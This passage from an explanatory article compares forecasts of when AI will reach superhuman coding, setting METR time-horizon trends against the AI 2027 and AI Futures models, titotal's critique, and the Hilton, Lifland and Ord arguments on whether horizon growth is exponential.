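| Single exponential, 4 months | May 2028 | June 2030 |
| Single exponential, 7 months | January 2030 | September 2033 |
| Double exponential | October 2027 | October 2028 |
| Fixed-ratio curve | October 2027 | August 2028 |

The dates span almost six years, although all the curves start from the same assumed horizon. The bending curves reach Jurkovic's threshold only seven months before the four-month single exponential does, but they reach Lifland's 20 to 22 months before it. The choice of threshold therefore also affects how much the choice of curve matters.

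An AI that reached the required horizon would still not quite be a superhuman coder, because the definition also requires speed and low cost. Lifland and Jurkovic add about four months for this, with an 80% interval from two weeks to 30 months. They then subtract about five weeks because companies may have better models internally than they have released. They combine these estimates in a simulation instead of reading a date off one curve.

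There is no measured trend to extrapolate for work that needs success rates near 100%. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. The share of broken or unfair tasks would also have to be far below 1%. Otherwise, a model that failed only those tasks would seem to fall short of 99% at every length.

### What moves the dates most

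The next table shows how many months each change adds to the date when the 50% horizon reaches 20,000 hours. Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest as before.

| Change | Single exponential, 4 months | Single exponential, 7 months | Double exponential | Fixed-ratio curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from 6 hours instead of 12 | 4 | 7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Require 80% success (horizon one fifth as long) | 9.3 | 16.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
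| Raise the threshold to 200,000 hours | 13.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Lengthen the starting doubling time by one month | 10.7 | 10.7 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Halve the bend | no bend | no bend | 5.5 | 6.7 |

With half the bend, the double exponential's doubling time halves every 48 months instead of every 24, and each doubling on the fixed-ratio curve takes 5% less time than the last instead of 10% less.

The first three changes all add doublings between the start and the threshold, and these extra doublings take far less time on the bending curves. On those curves, a one-month error in the starting doubling time shifts the date more than a twofold error in the starting horizon does. On the fixed-ratio curve, it shifts the date even more than a tenfold change in the threshold does.

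Changing the tasks alone can change the starting horizon. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November may change the starting horizon again. The uncertainty in a single model's horizon matters more. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, the single exponential with a four-month doubling time reaches a work-month between July 2026 and October 2027.

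The doubling time depends on which models the forecaster includes. In January 2026, METR calculated 197 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. If a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 doubles steadily at these rates, it reaches a work-month in early 2028, June 2027 or January 2027, respectively. It reaches ten work-years in November 2031, December 2029 or September 2028.

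The choice of which years to fit can thus move the date when a single exponential reaches ten work-years by more than three years. At 89 days per doubling, it gets there only three or four months after the two superexponential curves. An early date for superhuman AI therefore doesn't require superexponential growth, as long as the fastest recent pace continues for another two and a half years.

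## How far does the choice of curve move published forecasts?

In the timelines model behind AI 2027, replacing a single exponential with a fixed-ratio curve moves the forecast date for a superhuman coder 20 months earlier. In its successor, the AI Futures Model, a similar switch moves the date for an automated coder by five years with one forecaster's settings, and the date for superintelligence by more than a decade with the default settings. Both models contain many other assumptions, and changing those has also moved the dates by years.

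### The April 2025 model

Lifland and Jurkovic built two models to forecast when an AI company would first have a superhuman coder. The simpler one extrapolates METR's time horizon. It starts in April 2025 from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and runs until the horizon reaches the length each forecaster thinks a superhuman coder needs.

The starting doubling time of about 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9, is a compromise between a long trend and faster recent ones. METR's 50% horizon had doubled every 7 months since 2019, but every 3.5 months since 2024. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of coding problems, the doubling time was 2.5 months. The forecasters trusted the long trend most because it had the most data.

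They then assigned probabilities to the possible curve shapes. Lifland gave 45% to a single exponential, 45% to the fixed-ratio curve with a ratio of 0.9, and 10% to the subexponential curve with a ratio of 1.1. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. A simulation runs the model many times, each time picking a curve according to these probabilities and drawing random values for most of the other inputs. In the original version, the ratios and the 15-minute starting horizon were the same in every run.

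In the model, AI also speeds up AI research, which adds to the acceleration from the curve. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, compared with about 1.1 times for the AI of early 2025. Algorithms account for half of AI progress in the model, and the rest comes from computing power, which AI does not speed up. The model calculates how many months of progress are needed at the 2024 pace, then converts them into calendar time. Each month's worth of progress takes less calendar time as AI takes on more of the research.

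The table below follows Lifland's central estimates through these steps, with his ten-year threshold. The dates in the last row come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The other rows are calculations from the forecasters' inputs with a doubling time of 4.7 months, the median of the interval that the simulation draws from.

| Step | Single exponential | Fixed-ratio curve |
|---|---|---|
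| 16.3 doublings, from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours | 77 months | 39 months |
| Add the time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 81 months | 43 months |
| Allow for AI that speeds up research | 42 months | 22 months |
| Subtract the lead of unreleased models | 41 months | 21 months |
| Superhuman coder | September 2028 | January 2027 |

Before adjusting for the research speed-up, the two curves give dates 38 months apart. The speed-up cuts the calendar time on both curves by almost half, so the gap shrinks to 20 months. The same calculation with Jurkovic's threshold of 240 hours and his smaller estimate of the speed-up gives a gap of about ten months.

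Lifland's full simulation had a median of August 2027, between the two dates in the table, because its runs were divided between the curves. Its 80% interval ran from October 2025 to 2039. Most of that spread must come from the other inputs, such as the doubling time and the required horizon, since the choice between the two main curves moves the date by less than two years.

The second model, called benchmarks and gaps, starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best people on it, then added the months needed to master what the benchmark leaves out, such as very large codebases and projects without automatic feedback. Only one of these steps uses the time-horizon curve, so the shape of the curve matters less. Lifland gave this model considerably more weight than the simpler one.

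The medians and 80% intervals in April 2025 were as follows. FutureSearch's figures combine the views of three professional forecasters.

| Forecast of the superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | no forecast |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
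| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The year in AI 2027's title came from its lead author's forecast, not from either model. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says 2027 was roughly Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 by publication, but everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. Moving the story by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland describes the timelines forecast as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

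### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of both models. Among other objections, titotal saw no strong argument or data for giving 40% or more of the probability to a curve as unusual as the fixed-ratio one, which becomes infinite on the same date whatever the starting horizon.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* replies that a lower starting horizon should also mean a longer first doubling. It concedes that the original reasoning for the 45% weight was underdeveloped. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued in a footnote that the trend would bend more after allowing for companies releasing new models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that shorter delays make progress look faster than it is, and the response withdraws the argument. It still concludes that 45%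 was too low, mainly because AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

titotal also ran the time-horizon model backwards to see whether it could reproduce the past. In 2022, AI research came out at roughly 0.6 times its normal speed. A value of 1 is supposed to mean research without any help from AI, so a value below 1 makes no sense.

The cause was a programming error. If $u$ is the share of the required progress that AI has made, the code calculated the speed of algorithmic progress as

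$$m(u) = 1.1\left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^u$$

whereas Lifland had intended

$$m(u) = 1 + 0.1\left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^u$$

Both formulas start at 1.1 and end at 8.5. Halfway, the code's formula gives 3.06 and the intended one gives 1.87, so the published model overestimated how much AI would speed up research early on. Going back in time from the starting point, $u$ is negative, and the code's formula falls towards zero while the intended one stays above 1.

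According to the AI Futures Project, correcting this error alone delays the median forecast date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. With the central estimates in the first table, the correction adds about five months on the fixed-ratio curve and ten on the single exponential, so the choice of curve moves the date by 25 months instead of 20.

The correction also reversed which curve matched the past better. The original model made research before 2025 too slow, which stretched both curves over more calendar time. The single exponential had a shorter doubling time than the long-run record, so the stretching happened to bring it close to METR's early measurements. The fixed-ratio curve already had long doubling times in the past, and the stretching made them too long to match. With the error fixed, the fixed-ratio curve matches the record well. The single exponential misses the three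 earliest models but fits better than before from 2024 onwards.

The forecasters say the good match is largely luck, because they had not run the model backwards before publishing it. The comparison is also weak evidence for either curve, because changing the assumed research speed-up reversed the result without any change to the horizon curves.

titotal's more general complaint was that METR's data fit too many curves. As an example, titotal fitted two bending curves that match the measurements about equally well. On the fixed-ratio one, where each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last, the 80% horizon is infinite by 2030. On the other, which bends more gently, it is a few months.

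titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and read off when they would reach the forecasters' thresholds. titotal did not endorse any of them.

| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold (240 hours) | Lifland's threshold (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-ratio, each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's fixed-ratio curve with research speed-up | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
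| Single exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle upward bend fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Single exponential at the long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic curve that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

The two single exponentials give dates four to six years apart, a larger difference than the choice of curve made in the AI 2027 model. The gently superexponential curve reaches both thresholds later than the faster single exponential because it starts at a slower pace. A reader therefore can't tell whether a forecast's date is early or late only from knowing that it uses a superexponential curve.

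The AI Futures Project agreed that the data allow many curves and said this part of the critique would have fit on its own blog. titotal declined to offer an alternative model and advised people to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, but the project replied that people cannot avoid betting on a date. Somebody deciding whether to spend years at law school, for example, has to assume something about how soon AI will transform the profession, even if they never write down a number.

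The benchmarks-and-gaps model drew a related objection. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a logistic curve to RE-Bench scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2.0 and estimating that the best people can achieve 1.5. They reported that moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted the date by only about half a year. But titotal noted that they had tested only ceilings above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI never reaches 1.5, and when titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, AI was already close to it. Lifland and Jurkovic defended their estimate, which drew on METR's view of the highest achievable scores, but accepted that the RE-Bench step added little and left it out of their next model.

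### The graph that was nearly a double exponential

AI 2027's website illustrated the forecast with a curve that came from neither model. Lifland had meant to draw a simple fixed-ratio curve on which each doubling of the horizon took 15% less time than the last. After the critique, the team found that the code had applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon. It also did so only approximately. The curve it actually drew was

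$$\log H = a + b\,e^{0.395\,t^{1.15}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Without the exponent 1.15 this would be exactly a double exponential. With it, the curve bends slightly more sharply but still has a finite value on every date.

The AI Futures Project compared the graph with simulations that, like the scenario, reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. The drawn curve was at the upper edge of those simulations in 2025 but reached similar values by the start of 2027. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's text, had pointed to new METR measurements near the curve as early support for the forecast. The project now says the measurements were minor evidence, mostly about how fast the horizon was doubling rather than whether the doublings were getting shorter.

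### How the dates moved during 2025

Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025, mainly in response to comments from another critic, Peter Johnson. The median of the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to February 2029. Lifland and Jurkovic's page lists what each change did to that median:

| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Model the diminishing returns to research effort | 13 months later |
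| Let the chance of a bend rise as the horizon grows | 5 months later |
| Add uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later |
| Add uncertainty about how much each doubling shortens | 1 month later |
| Raise software's starting share of progress from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |
| Update the growth of computing power and staff | no change |

The effects do not add up exactly to the total of 18 months, because Lifland estimated each from a separate batch of simulations. The two changes to the shape of the curve account for about six months. In the revised model, only a quarter of the runs use a superexponential curve from the start. In others, the curve becomes superexponential later. This switch is more likely at longer horizons, where Lifland thinks the case for superexponential growth is stronger.

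In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, the same two changes cancelled out. The new schedule for the bend made the median a month earlier, and the uncertainty about the bend's strength made it a month later. Other changes moved the overall median from December 2028 to March 2030.

Fixing the programming error as well moved the median of the time-horizon model to November 2029. The total shift of 27 months is larger than the gap between the two curves in the original model. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, which is still substantial. The forecasters consider corrections of this size normal in such a young field.

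The authors had also become less confident in the fast doubling time. By December 2025, their median estimate had risen from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes showed how hard the pace was to estimate. It implied a doubling time of about seven months when measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but about four months when measured from the model's start date in April.

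### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with the AI Futures Model, in which the time horizon depends on effective compute and not directly on the date. Each simulated AI company improves its algorithms at a rate that depends on its growing supply of computing power and human researchers, and on AI that does part of the work. Better algorithms and larger training runs raise effective compute, which lengthens the horizon until the company has an automated coder.

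After that, the results depend mostly on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The last milestone is superintelligence, an AI whose lead over the best people at virtually every cognitive task is twice their lead over the median professional.

The table shows how the total effective compute needed for a given number of doublings depends on the doubling difficulty factor $d$. Compute is measured in orders of magnitude, and each total is given as a multiple of the orders of magnitude needed for the first doubling.

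| Doublings | $d = 1$ | $d = 0.92$ | $d = 0.85$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 15 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 10.1 | 6.4 |
| Infinitely many | no finite amount | 12.5 | 6.7 |

Fifteen doublings would take a horizon of 2.4 hours to almost 40 working years. If the curve doesn't bend ($d = 1$), these doublings need about two thirds more effective compute than at $d = 0.92$. The calendar time can grow by much more than two thirds, because the forecasters expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so each further order of magnitude takes longer to reach.

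The central estimate of 0.92 for $d$ is largely a judgement. Lifland used his experience of coding projects to compare how hard different doublings seemed, without knowing what his answers would imply for $d$. His comparison of the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks implied a value of about 0.93, at which the week step needs about two thirds as much effective compute as the hour step. His comparison of the week step with the step from one year to four years implied about 0.7, at which the year step needs only about 13% as much as the week step.

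He therefore intuitively expected the curve to stay fairly straight for now and bend sharply once horizons reach weeks or months, which a constant $d$ cannot reproduce. The AI Futures Project tried other formulas but found no comparably simple one that fitted his intuitions better. It rejected 0.7 as the overall value because the resulting curve matched the past poorly and looked too steep compared with other trends.

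### Later dates with the same kind of curve

With median settings, the new model puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the January 2027 of the old model's fixed-ratio curve. Both dates assume that each doubling gets easier, so a switch to a straight line cannot explain the delay. The AI Futures Project breaks it down as follows:

| Reason for the later date | Approximate delay |
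|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| The company's computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly for how the time horizon grows | 1 year |

The old model assumed that doubling the speed of research would double the rate of software progress indefinitely. In the new model, further improvements get harder to find, so the same help from AI achieves less. The programming error that titotal found also made the old model overstate that help. Among the new estimates, 0.6 years of the delay comes from 80% horizons that grew more slowly during 2025 than the old model predicted.

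Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, which has weaker speed and cost requirements than the superhuman coder. He then moved the median by hand to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions.

### Changing only the bend

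The model's website lets anyone change $d$ alone. With the default settings, raising $d$ from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast date of superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045. With the site's faster settings, chosen to match a 2027 scenario, raising $d$ from 0.85 to 1 moves the date from December 2027 to November 2034.

The superexponential bend makes the forecast date almost seven years earlier in the faster settings and more than eleven years earlier in the default ones. The faster settings without the bend give November 2034, while the default settings with it give July 2034. Someone who rejects the superexponential curve can therefore still arrive close to the default forecast by choosing faster settings for the rest of the model.

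Kokotajlo tested the curve's shape and its doubling time separately. His own settings gave an automated coder in about 2029. When he replaced the superexponential trend with an exponential one, the date moved about five years later, to 2034. When he then shortened the exponential's doubling time to about four months, close to the pace since 2024, the date moved four years earlier, to 2030.

METR's range for the automated coder, 2028 to 2050, is much wider than Kokotajlo's five-year difference. METR's range covers different degrees of bend in the curve, while Kokotajlo compared a single superexponential setting with a straight line. METR adds that there is little data on how strongly future growth will bend.

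These comparisons all hold the required horizon fixed, but the AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo doubts this is right. He takes a one-month horizon to mean that AI is a better choice than a person for coding tasks much shorter than a month and a worse choice for much longer ones. On that reading, an exponential trend would never produce AI that beats people at tasks of every length. Anyone who expects both an exponential trend and such an AI has to interpret the horizon differently, and may then also need a different threshold for the automated coder.

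## Why might each doubling become easier as AI improves?

In a 2026 interview with AXRP, Lifland put about 90% probability on the time-horizon curve being superexponential, twice as much as in the AI 2027 forecast. His two main reasons don't depend on AI speeding up AI research. The first is that an AI that beats people at everything should have an infinite time horizon, which a single exponential never reaches. The second is that planning and error correction should help with tasks of any length, so an AI that has learned them on month-long tasks should need to learn little more for two-month ones.

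### The infinite-horizon argument

The first argument has four steps:

1. At some date, AI will be better than the best people at essentially every task, however long.
2. Such an AI would succeed at most tasks of every length, so its time horizon would be infinite.
3. A single exponential is finite on every date, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than that.
4. The horizon is unlikely to jump straight from steady doubling to infinity, so it should bend upward for a while beforehand.

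Step 2 depends on how METR scores success. METR counts the share of tasks an AI completes, whether or not a person would have done better. An AI could outperform everyone at ten-year tasks and still complete only 30% of them, which would put its 50% horizon under ten years. Lifland and Jurkovic conceded this in their 2025 forecast.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland, raised a related problem. METR bases a task's length only on the times of people who succeeded at it. Suppose only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and that person needs an hour. An AI that succeeds at 30% of such tasks is far better at them than almost everyone, yet its 50% horizon on them is less than an hour. Lifland prefers to base the definition on someone typical for the job, assuming they eventually finish.

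Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, which does theoretical work on AI alignment, thinks an infinite horizon is a poor abstraction because it assumes perfect reliability. If an AI succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks, it must succeed less often at ten-million-year tasks, even if each is just ten of the shorter tasks in a row. It would complete ten in a row about 90% of the time, and its success rate would drop below 50% at around 69 in a row, so its horizon would be enormous but finite.

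Lifland called this his main reason to doubt a finite-time singularity. But he also found it hard to believe that an AI at the limits of intelligence would almost always fail at tasks of some particular length. He guessed, without much confidence, that AI better than people would have an infinite horizon on a task suite with no bugs or ambiguities. Flawed tasks in METR's actual suite would keep the horizon finite.

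*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* objects to step 1 because the argument partly assumes its conclusion. Someone who expects the horizon to keep doubling steadily can instead conclude that AI will not surpass humans at everything on its current path. The argument can only persuade people who already expect AI to do so by some finite date.

Even for those people, it doesn't establish when the doublings would start to speed up. A horizon that becomes infinite in 2060 could double at a steady rate until the 2050s, and by then it would have long passed every threshold forecasters use for a superhuman coder. When Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as reasonably put the singularity in 2045 as in 2027, Lifland replied that forecasts will depend on intuition until people agree on a trend and how to extend it.

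Researchers can at least test step 4. If AI is getting disproportionately better at long tasks, its success rate should fall less steeply with task length than it used to. Lifland expects this flattening but said it may not have started yet.

### Measuring AI against people

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* avoids the scoring problem by comparing AI with people at each task length. METR timed people on its tasks and also recorded how often they failed. A logistic curve fitted to their success rates passes through 50% at 98 minutes and falls to 22% at 16 hours. The human-relative horizon is the task length at which a model's curve crosses the human one. On shorter tasks, the model is more reliable than the people were.

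If $h_m$ and $\beta_m$ are the model's 50% horizon and steepness, and $h_p$ and $\beta_p$ are the values for people, the two curves cross at

$$\log H = \frac{\beta_m \log h_m - \beta_p \log h_p}{\beta_m - \beta_p}$$

GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's older suite was 137 minutes, but its human-relative horizon was about 4.5 hours. People did better on tasks longer than that because their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

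If a model is already better than humans at short tasks, the denominator reaches zero and $H$ becomes infinite when the model's steepness falls to the human value. The ordinary 50% horizon becomes infinite only if the steepness falls to zero, which would mean that long tasks are no harder than short ones. The infinite-horizon argument is therefore much more plausible for the human-relative horizon.

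The author found that this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. A hyperbolic curve fitted to it becomes infinite on 2 September 2026. METR thinks the people it timed had too little incentive to persist with long tasks, so the author also tried stronger human baselines. Assuming people could complete 50% of 16-hour tasks moves the date to 28 December 2026, and assuming they could complete 80% moves it to 16 April 2027. Extending only the trend in steepness gives a date of about 2029, though that trend is very noisy.

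METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out as the author was finishing. Claude's steepness was 0.40 (with base-2 logarithms), almost the same as the human 0.38, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 0.58. The human-relative horizon was 440 minutes for the OpenAI model and 444 billion minutes, or about 3.7 million working years, for Claude. But if people could complete half of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Claude's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes and the OpenAI model's would be 39.4.

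The author warns against taking the 444 billion literally and asks for better human data. One assumption about people changes Claude's horizon by a factor of 12 billion, so the projected dates deserve little weight. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* says the human horizon is short because people are unwilling to spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay. An AI could therefore match METR's human curve, which is based on people who often gave up, and still be far behind people with a reason to finish.

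### Skills that carry over to longer tasks

The second argument starts from how people manage long projects. AI Futures Project gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook one stage at a time and did not need a special skill for twenty-year projects. He programmed a website, raised money and hired people, and changed course when something failed. This takes memory, planning and the ability to learn whatever the next stage requires.

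If long projects depend on these general skills, an AI that can do a one-year project already has most of what it needs for a longer one. Going from one second to one day should take more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, although both multiply the horizon by roughly the same factor. Lifland adds that a general skill is useful many times over. An AI that gets better at noticing its own mistakes, for example, improves on many kinds of task and at many points within each long task. Each doubling should then take less progress than the last, which is what a doubling difficulty factor below 1 means in the AI Futures Model.

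*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* finds this plausible but doubts that skills transfer as well in AI as in people. Companies often hire somebody for years after a one-week trial, because people who do well for a week usually do well for longer. AI can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs.

METR's day-long tasks also look more like work trials than a real day's work. An AI that can do a real week of work might be able to chain many weeks together, but by then its horizon on METR's tasks could be several months. The bend might therefore start later on METR's chart than the argument suggests. It could also start earlier in AI companies than elsewhere, if their projects are short and easy to split up.

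### Hilton's case against a superexponential fit

Hilton argued in 2025 that a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons, or to similar measurements, deserves no more than about 5% of the probability. He thinks superexponential growth is fairly likely eventually, once AI speeds up AI research, and he accepts that progress could soon be faster than it has been recently. But he objects to extrapolating the rate at which the trend has steepened.

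His main reason is that the recent speed-up can be explained by reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. The newest models in METR's data were reasoning models, which companies had trained with a lot of it. Companies started with little computing power for this training and could increase it very quickly. Once reinforcement learning costs about as much as the older kinds of training, it can only grow as fast as they do, and the horizon's growth should return to something closer to its long-run pace. Another new method might cause another jump, but we can't tell from this one how often such methods appear.

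*METR Time Horizons* similarly predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing power. It estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

Even without this explanation, Hilton would expect the speed-up to be temporary. Many things affect the time horizon, including the inputs to AI development and the choice of tasks, so its trend is likely to fluctuate temporarily. He also thought a straight line fitted the measurements reasonably well, and that AI was not yet contributing enough to AI research to make the trend curve.

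Hilton also has a theoretical argument for a single exponential. When a task is twice as long, the AI has to do twice as much work before it learns whether it succeeded. Doubling an AI's horizon should therefore take about twice as much computing power for training. If computing power grows exponentially, so does the horizon. Training algorithms have also become exponentially more efficient, so the horizon's growth is still a single exponential when their improvement is included.

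Hilton finds the transferable-skills argument vague, and doubts that any skill lets people do projects of arbitrary length. A project that takes ten million human-years may well be harder than ten separate million-year projects, because somebody has to combine ten intricate pieces of work. He compares the argument to one about chess Elo ratings, which measure a player's strength. By the same reasoning, a chess program should need fewer new skills to go from 3,400 to 3,500 than from 2,400 to 2,500, since it would already have mastered general tactics, but Hilton says this is not what happened.

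Lifland replied that he mostly agreed about the data and that the probability he gave to a bend came from the conceptual arguments. But he thought the chess comparison was wrong. A rating of 3,400 is far above any person's and may be close to the limit of how well anyone can play. An AI that can do million-year tasks is only about as good as the best people, who are rated around 2,800, and it would need to improve only very slightly to do ten-million-year tasks. He suggested that the equivalent step in chess would be from 2,799.99 to 2,799.991. He couldn't think of any new skill he would need to continue a coding project from one million years to ten million.

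Hilton and Lifland disagree mainly about what an AI has to practise. Hilton's estimate of the training cost assumes that an AI learns to do longer tasks by attempting them. If it can learn the skills on shorter tasks, each doubling of the horizon need not cost twice as much as the last. The two probabilities also conflict less than they seem to, because Hilton's 5% is for a curve fitted to measurements, whereas Lifland's 90% comes mainly from a view about what long tasks require.

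For his own forecasts, Hilton recommends a single exponential that weights recent data more heavily for shorter forecasts. A one-year forecast would use roughly the last year of data, and a five-year forecast roughly the last five years.

More recently, Hilton asked whether progress in mathematics counts against his view. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had noticed that each year AI could solve problems that take mathematicians about ten times as long as those it could solve the year before, from five seconds for school arithmetic to about 100 minutes for an International Mathematical Olympiad problem. At that pace, Brown didn't expect AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous problems worth $1 million each, until perhaps 2028. According to Brown, AI solved one much sooner.

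Hilton says that a careful study confirming faster-than-exponential growth here would be substantial evidence against his argument. The study would need to account for the computing power spent on each problem and for people hearing mostly about the successes. A commenter on his post argued that Brown's pace was too slow from the start. At a constant success rate of about 83%, AI went from one-minute problems in September 2024 to olympiad problems in July 2025. The surprise could then come from Brown underestimating a steep single exponential.

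### Two models of why long tasks fail

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. A long task is then a chain of steps, and failing at any one of them ruins the whole. The success rate falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon $h$ as the half-life:

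$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

An AI with a 50% horizon of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and one sixteenth of four-hour tasks. It completes 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes, so its 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon.

Hilton suggested that the hardest step matters more than the number of steps. A longer task has more steps and is therefore more likely to contain a very hard one. In his model, a task draws $n_T$ random numbers, which stand for the difficulties of its steps, and the AI draws $n_M$ from the same distribution. The AI succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Each of the $n_M + n_T$ numbers is equally likely to be the highest overall, so

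$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{n_M}{n_M + n_T}$$

If $n_T$ is proportional to the task's length, Hilton's model gives exactly METR's logistic curve with a steepness of 1 (using natural logarithms), and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Hilton ran METR's code on 14 models and got steepnesses from 0.71 to 1.13, mostly a little below 1, as he would expect if task lengths are noisy measures of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues measured a four- to sixfold gap between the two horizons, which also fits Hilton's model better than Ord's.

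If the error rate falls exponentially, the horizon grows as a single exponential in both models. In Ord's model, the chance of failure per minute is $\ln 2 / h$, where $h$ is the horizon in minutes, so halving that chance doubles the horizon. In Hilton's model, the horizon is proportional to $n_M$, and the chance of failing at a short task of length $t$ is about $t/h$, so halving that chance also doubles the horizon. For the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, the error rate has to fall faster than exponentially.

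Hilton notes that Ord's model omits recovery from small errors and that his own omits failures on all but the hardest step. Ord replied that his constant failure rate was a first approximation, and that he expected better models to beat it.

### What error recovery changes

Suppose an AI makes one serious mistake per hour of human-length work and recovers from 80% of them. The other 20% are fatal, so Ord's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 3.5 hours. If the AI recovers from 90%, half as many mistakes are fatal and the horizon doubles. It doubles again at 95%, and again at 97.5%.

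If the recovery rate rises by two percentage points a month, the horizon's first doubling takes five months, the second takes two and a half, and the horizon becomes infinite in month ten, when the AI recovers from every mistake. This is hyperbolic growth. If instead the share of mistakes the AI can't recover from halves every five months, the horizon doubles every five months and never becomes infinite. Error recovery therefore makes each doubling faster than the last if the recovery rate climbs steadily to 100%, but not if the last few unrecoverable mistakes get harder to eliminate.

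Models seem to be getting better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read through failed attempts and found that newer models adapted much better than an older version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked.

Better recovery might also make failure less likely as a task goes on. The Weibull curve, which statisticians use to study how long things last, allows for this:

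$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(t/s)^\kappa}$$

The scale $s$ stretches the curve, and the shape $\kappa$ determines how the risk of failure changes during the task. A shape of 1 gives Ord's constant risk, while a lower value means the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and got a shape near 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, which he took as a sign that people correct their errors better than the models do. Ord then dropped his assumption of a constant rate.

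The table shows the success rates that each curve predicts, with task length as a multiple of the 50% horizon.

| Task length | Constant risk | Hardest subtask | Weibull, $\kappa = 0.6$ (AI) | Weibull, $\kappa = 0.37$ (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 91% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 9% | 6% | 20% |

A falling risk within each task doesn't by itself make the horizon double faster. If the shape $\kappa$ stays the same and the scale $s$ doubles at fixed intervals, so does the horizon. Ord found roughly this pattern, with the models' values of $\kappa$ clustering around 0.6 and changing little over the years while $s$ grew. So far, AI has improved by about the same factor at all task lengths, without the flattening that Lifland expects.

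It is also unclear whether the falling risk reflects error recovery. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that differences between tasks produce the same pattern. Suppose an AI has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its average success rate is about 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. The risk of failure seems to almost vanish after the first hour, although it is constant within each task. GPT-5's uneven record on tasks of similar length suggests that such differences are large. Researchers need repeated runs on the same tasks to separate the two explanations.

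### Tasks that AI can check for itself

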